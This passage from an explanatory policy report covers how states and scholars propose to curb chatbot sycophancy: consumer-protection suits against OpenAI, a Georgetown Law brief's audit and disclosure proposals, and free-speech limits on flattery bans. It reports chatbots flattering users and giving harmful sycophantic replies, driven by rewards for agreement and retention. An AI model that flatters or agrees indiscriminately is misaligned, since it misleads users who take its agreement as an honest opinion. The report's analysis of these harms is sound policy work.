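All the incidents in the complaints may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

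The states are suing under consumer protection laws, which don't mention flattery, and much of their case is about deception. The Arizona Attorney General's Office titled its announcement *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, and the states say that OpenAI misled people into believing it tested ChatGPT adequately. This approach has two advantages over the new child safety laws: it can protect adults, and it makes a company's own statements matter. For example, OpenAI's rules for its models prohibited flattering users, and the company said in January 2026 that it doesn't optimise for time spent. If internal records contradicted such statements, the states could use those records in their case.

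The suits could also produce evidence about profit. Before a trial, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. The states could ask for the results of the HH test, including how much more often people returned, a figure OpenAI has never published. A settlement might keep those documents private.

Settlements can still be expensive. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, ending a trial over teenage social media addiction and settling claims by nearly every state. ChatGPT's advertising would take six years to bring in that much at the $3 billion annualised rate that OpenAI reported after Cyber Monday. A chatbot company that expects a similar bill has a strong reason to be careful with teenagers. The effect on flattery is less certain, because the most serious claims concern suicide and violence, and a company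 could reduce those risks without making its chatbot less flattering about everyday things such as users' essays.

### Proposals to change what companies reward

A 2025 Georgetown Law brief proposes changes to companies' internal decisions. Two of its three authors, Stephanie Nguyen and Samuel Levine, held senior posts at the FTC, and the third, Erie Meyer, was chief technologist at the federal consumer finance regulator. They doubt that companies will adopt the proposals voluntarily, because some would conflict with how the companies make money.

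Several proposals correspond closely to problems described in earlier sections:

- **Publish sycophancy tests before release.** Benchmarks can rank the same company's models very differently, so a company free to choose its own could choose a flattering one.
- **Audit training data for rewards for agreement or flattery.** Sharma and colleagues' study of Anthropic's data shows that this is feasible. An auditor would also need to examine the reward model, because training can amplify a small preference.
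- **Document who approves each release.** A record would show who overruled the staff who thought that HH felt off.
- **Separate decisions about safety from decisions about revenue.** The people who judge whether a chatbot flatters too much would not also have to meet a target for daily users.
- **Stop paying executives for sycophantic design that raises retention at the expense of safety.** This is the closest the brief comes to limiting engagement targets. A company could still set a target for daily users, as OpenAI did, but it would have to reward safety results too.

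Under other proposals in the brief, companies would study whether long conversations and long-term memory make chatbots more sycophantic, and publish the results. They would also notify users who have received harmful sycophantic replies and stop making money from minors' data. A company that couldn't control dangerous sycophancy in a chatbot would recall the chatbot entirely, somewhat as OpenAI did when it withdrew HH.

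It would also be useful for companies to disclose what their A/B tests show about flattery and retention. The brief asks whether companies designed memory features to increase engagement or subscription revenue, but it does not ask for those results. They would show whether a company had an incentive to flatter, how large that incentive was and whether managers knew about it.

In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about sycophantic and delusional outputs, making some similar demands. The blog Pascal's Chatbot Q&As considers the letter justified overall but warns that publicly logging every harmful output could endanger privacy and overwhelm both companies and the public. It would prefer to give regulators confidential audits and the public a less detailed version. California has adopted the confidential part of this proposal.

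### Free speech, warmth and adults' choice

A ban on flattery restricts what a chatbot may say, and US courts usually apply their strictest test to laws that restrict speech because of its content. Courts haven't settled whether chatbot output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge declined, at an early stage of Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, to hold that it does. Character.AI and Google later settled several lawsuits over minors' use of chatbots, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. Settlements don't create precedent.

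New York's ban on flattery and personal opinions looks more vulnerable to a free speech challenge than California's time limits, which apply whatever the chatbot says. Rules about training and testing may also be safer. For example, a requirement to measure sycophancy before release doesn't forbid the chatbot from saying anything, though companies might object to having to publish the results.

CCIA's practical objection is that a broad ban would harm useful products, such as tutoring that adapts to the student, creative writing, and special education tools that use emotional engagement to motivate learners. This is a serious concern, since a child who has struggled with fractions for an hour may need encouragement to continue. But encouragement doesn't have to be indiscriminate, and Fujiwara and colleagues' results suggest that students might even prefer a tutor that praised only real progress.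 California's wording leaves room for such a tutor. Whether New York's does depends on how the attorney general and the courts interpret "flattery".

A company may also decide that excluding children is the safest response. Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill in 2025 because it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of such products (Newsday, 2025). That bill would have required companies to ensure that chatbots could not encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations. SB 1119 instead requires reasonable measures, which a company can take without guaranteeing that every reply is safe. CCIA warns that restrictions could push teenagers toward foreign or underground companion services, but its letter gives no evidence of how many would switch.

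The case for a ban is weaker for adults. Noshin and colleagues found that some adults value affirmation they know is excessive. People are free to have friends who are too kind, and an adult who wants a flattering companion can reasonably claim the same freedom. This argument is strongest when users knowingly choose the flattery, and weaker when they mistake the chatbot's agreement for an unbiased opinion.

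A law could respect both groups by requiring chatbots to be candid by default and letting adults turn on more affirmation. Companies would still profit from people who like flattery, but they would have to offer it openly. Neither state has passed such a law, and companies still choose how much their chatbots flatter adults with verified ages.
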